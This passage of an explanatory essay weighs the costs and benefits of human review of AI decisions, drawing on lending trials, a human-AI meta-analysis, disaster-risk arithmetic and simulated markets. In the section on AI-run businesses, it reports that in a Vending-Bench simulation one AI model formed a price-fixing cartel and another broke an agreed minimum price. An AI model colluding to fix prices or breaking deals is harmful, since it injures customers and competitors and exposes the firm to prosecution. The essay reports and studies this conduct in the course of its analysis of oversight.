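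*Rise of the Machines* reports a randomized trial with a less favorable result for people. According to the researchers' slides, it took place at one of the ten largest auto lenders. Loans approved by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% fewer defaults than loans approved through the human process. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complicated ones.

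Costello and colleagues found that people helped most with borrowers about whom little was known, so the two trials' results for hard cases seem inconsistent. One likely reason is that suppliers learn about their customers through repeated trade, while a car lender may see a borrower only once. The auto lender's staff also did worst where their own incentives were most likely to conflict with the company's. The auto trial replaced human decisions with automated ones, so it doesn't show what would happen if people checked the algorithm's decisions.

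Two other experiments varied how people worked with AI. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes one in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations. Encouraging reviewers costs far less than adding more of them, so a firm may be able to improve ineffective review at little expense.

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports the other trial, run with a large German savings bank. The researchers gave bankers the final say over an AI's investment advice, then randomly assigned customers to receive either the AI's advice or the advice the bankers had approved. The bankers' changes made the advice neither better nor worse on average. But customers followed the advice more closely when a banker had been involved, and earned more as a result.

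Human involvement can therefore make a service more valuable to customers without improving the machine's decisions. But the customers seem to have been responding more to the reassurance of a human's involvement than to any belief that the advice was better. A banker who approved everything without reading it might have reassured them just as well, so a company may gain as much commercially from oversight that is only formal as from oversight that is effective.

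Most trials take place inside one firm, which limits what they can show about survival. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that field experiments are harder to design and pay for than laboratory ones. In one of its examples, researchers randomly assigned 3,144 customers to 40 sales agents, with or without an AI assistant. Such a trial can measure sales, but it can't compare survival between firms because all 40 agents work for the same one.

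A lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang shows what researchers might learn when a whole company changes who makes its decisions. According to slides on the case, people made the decisions until 2020, an AI made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and loan officers then returned to decide with the AI's recommendations. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found that the officers added more profit when a decision depended on information that is hard to put into numbers. The company did not assign these arrangements at random, so changes in the economy could distort comparisons between the periods. It evidently decided that it had gone too far in removing people, and it survived long enough to bring them back.

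### When a reviewer makes the machine worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of 0.07 to 0.39.

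The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the two together beat either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI.

In one of the experiments, the AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

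At the invented lender's price of $4 a review, checking 100 decisions costs $400. If accuracy were the same as in the bird task, reviewers would prevent 17 errors, so review would save money whenever an error cost more than about $24. If accuracy were the same as in the hotel task, reviewers would add four errors, so review would hurt the firm even if it were free. This supports the hypothesis that the effect of oversight depends on how capable the AI is.

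However, in over 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, often on every case. Only three experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance. The meta-analysis is therefore poor evidence about risk-based review, in which people never see most decisions. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the meta-analysis, argues that experiments often give participants too little chance to learn when the AI is wrong. Employees who use one system for years might do better.

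People can also improve on a strong AI if the two make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than people or AI models alone. But a firm that needed several people for each decision would pay far more than $4.

### Why average accuracy misses disasters

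Most of these experiments count every error equally. Suppose the invented lender's software makes 2,000 ordinary errors a year, each costing $200, and has a 5% annual chance of a failure that costs $40 million. Reviewers halve the chance of that failure, but they also spoil some good decisions, which raises ordinary errors to 2,500 a year.

| Expected yearly cost | Without reviewers | With reviewers |
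|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | $400,000 | $500,000 |
| Disasters | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Review | $0 | $400,000 |
| Total | $2,400,000 | $1,900,000 |

Accuracy falls from 98% to 97.5%, yet the reviewers save the lender $500,000 a year on average. In any year without a disaster, they appear to waste $500,000. Vaccaro and colleagues also note that keeping people involved can be worthwhile if they prevent rare, very damaging errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average. Chatrath and colleagues' framework for deciding which cases need human review, described earlier, allows a firm to set a limit on severe losses in addition to its target for average reliability.

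A trial would have trouble measuring that benefit. Suppose 500 firms review strictly and 500 do not, for three years. If 1% of firms without review suffer a disaster each year, that group should have about 15 disasters. If review halves the risk, the other group should have seven or eight, and the trial has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference. At a rate of 0.2% a year, the group without review would have about three disasters. Even if there were five, all in that group, chance alone would produce a split that uneven in one of every 16 trials with five disasters.

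A trial needs about 65 disasters in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a halved risk, according to the sample-size formula for survival studies. Reaching that total would take roughly 2,900 firms over three years if 1% of firms without review have a disaster each year, and 14,500 if 0.2% do. The trial could need more firms than this, because firms that use the same AI model may all fail on the same day, and 15 disasters with one cause count as closer to one observation than to 15.

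Researchers could count near misses instead of disasters, such as a wrong payment that the bank reversed within an hour. But near misses are useful only if whatever prevents them also prevents disasters. At Knight Capital, reviewers who caught ordinary trading errors might still have missed the server with the old code. Safely planting severe errors would be a better test of whether reviewers catch them, although it can't show how often the machine makes them.

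### Businesses run by AI agents

Project Vend, a trial by Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs, put an AI agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Programmer Simon Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the agent's instructions, which told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, the shop lost money at first, partly because employees persuaded the agent to sell them metal cubes far below cost.

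The business became profitable in the second phase, with newer AI models and additional shops in New York and London. Anthropic also gave the agent new tools, including one for collecting payment before it ordered goods, and an AI manager named Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% after the manager was added, though The Decoder reports that it struggled with authority. Because so much changed at once, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from supervision, and the new supervisor was itself an AI.

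Andon Labs had installed seven such machines in company offices by August 2025. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the agents made all the business decisions, and Andon Labs staff could restock the machines for a fee. People therefore supplied labor but did not oversee the agents' decisions.

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version, Vending-Bench. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second edition, in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers and other disruptions. Each model's score is its average over five runs. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000, and that it formed a cartel to fix prices in a competitive version where several agents sold at the same location.

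In a later competition between three models, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

These tests compare AI models with one another, not supervised agents with unsupervised ones. Adding supervision would be simple. In half the runs, a person could spend six minutes of each simulated day checking the agent's orders and prices. At $40 an hour, this would cost the business $1,460 over the year, or 13% of Opus 5's final balance, so the person would have to prevent at least that much in losses.

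But the simulation scores an agent by its balance and leaves out some of the ways a real company can lose money. A supervisor who broke up the cartel would lower the agent's balance, although the same decision could save a real company from prosecution. Unless the simulation included fines, lawsuits and the loss of angry customers, it would exaggerate how much oversight handicaps a company.

### A simulated market with bankruptcies

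Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy of 300 firms for 300 days in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*. A small language model decided for each firm whether to buy AI services and, in half the runs, insurance against AI failures. To estimate the losses, the researchers had a real AI agent carry out office tasks in a sealed-off computer environment and converted its mistakes into dollars.

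They ran each version three times. At the end of the runs with insurance, 84% of firms were using AI, compared with 75% in the runs without insurance. In total, four firms went bankrupt with insurance and 13 without it. Insurance kept more firms open even though they paid $7.8 million in premiums and received only $4.7 million in claims. Human review could have the same effect, lowering profit in an ordinary year but preventing the loss that would ruin the firm.

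The simulation varied insurance, not human review, and it held moral hazard constant, so insured firms didn't become more careless. In practice, insurance reduces a firm's own loss from an error, which weakens its incentive to pay reviewers unless insurers charge careless firms more.

Yuan and colleagues checked whether their simulated firms behaved plausibly, but some of the checks could hardly fail. One confirmed that firms considered only some of the four AI suppliers, but the program never showed them more than three. The finding that firms copied their neighbors is more informative. However, a language model may copy because it was trained on text about companies that do, and it may copy more or less than real managers do.

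A simulated market can test whether the steps of an argument lead to its conclusion, but it can't measure the size of the effect, which depends on numbers the modeler chooses. Suppose the cost of review raises a firm's yearly risk of closing by 0.3 percentage points, and review prevents half of all disasters, each of which would close the firm. If disasters strike 1% of unreviewed firms a year, review prevents 0.5 points of closures, so it lowers a firm's overall risk of closing. If they strike only 0.2%, review prevents 0.1 points and raises the overall risk.

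A computer could simulate a million firms at each disaster rate and estimate both results very precisely. Trials could supply realistic values for the cost of review and the share of errors it corrects, and market-share studies could show how customers respond. The disaster rate would still have to come from records of many real firms over many years.
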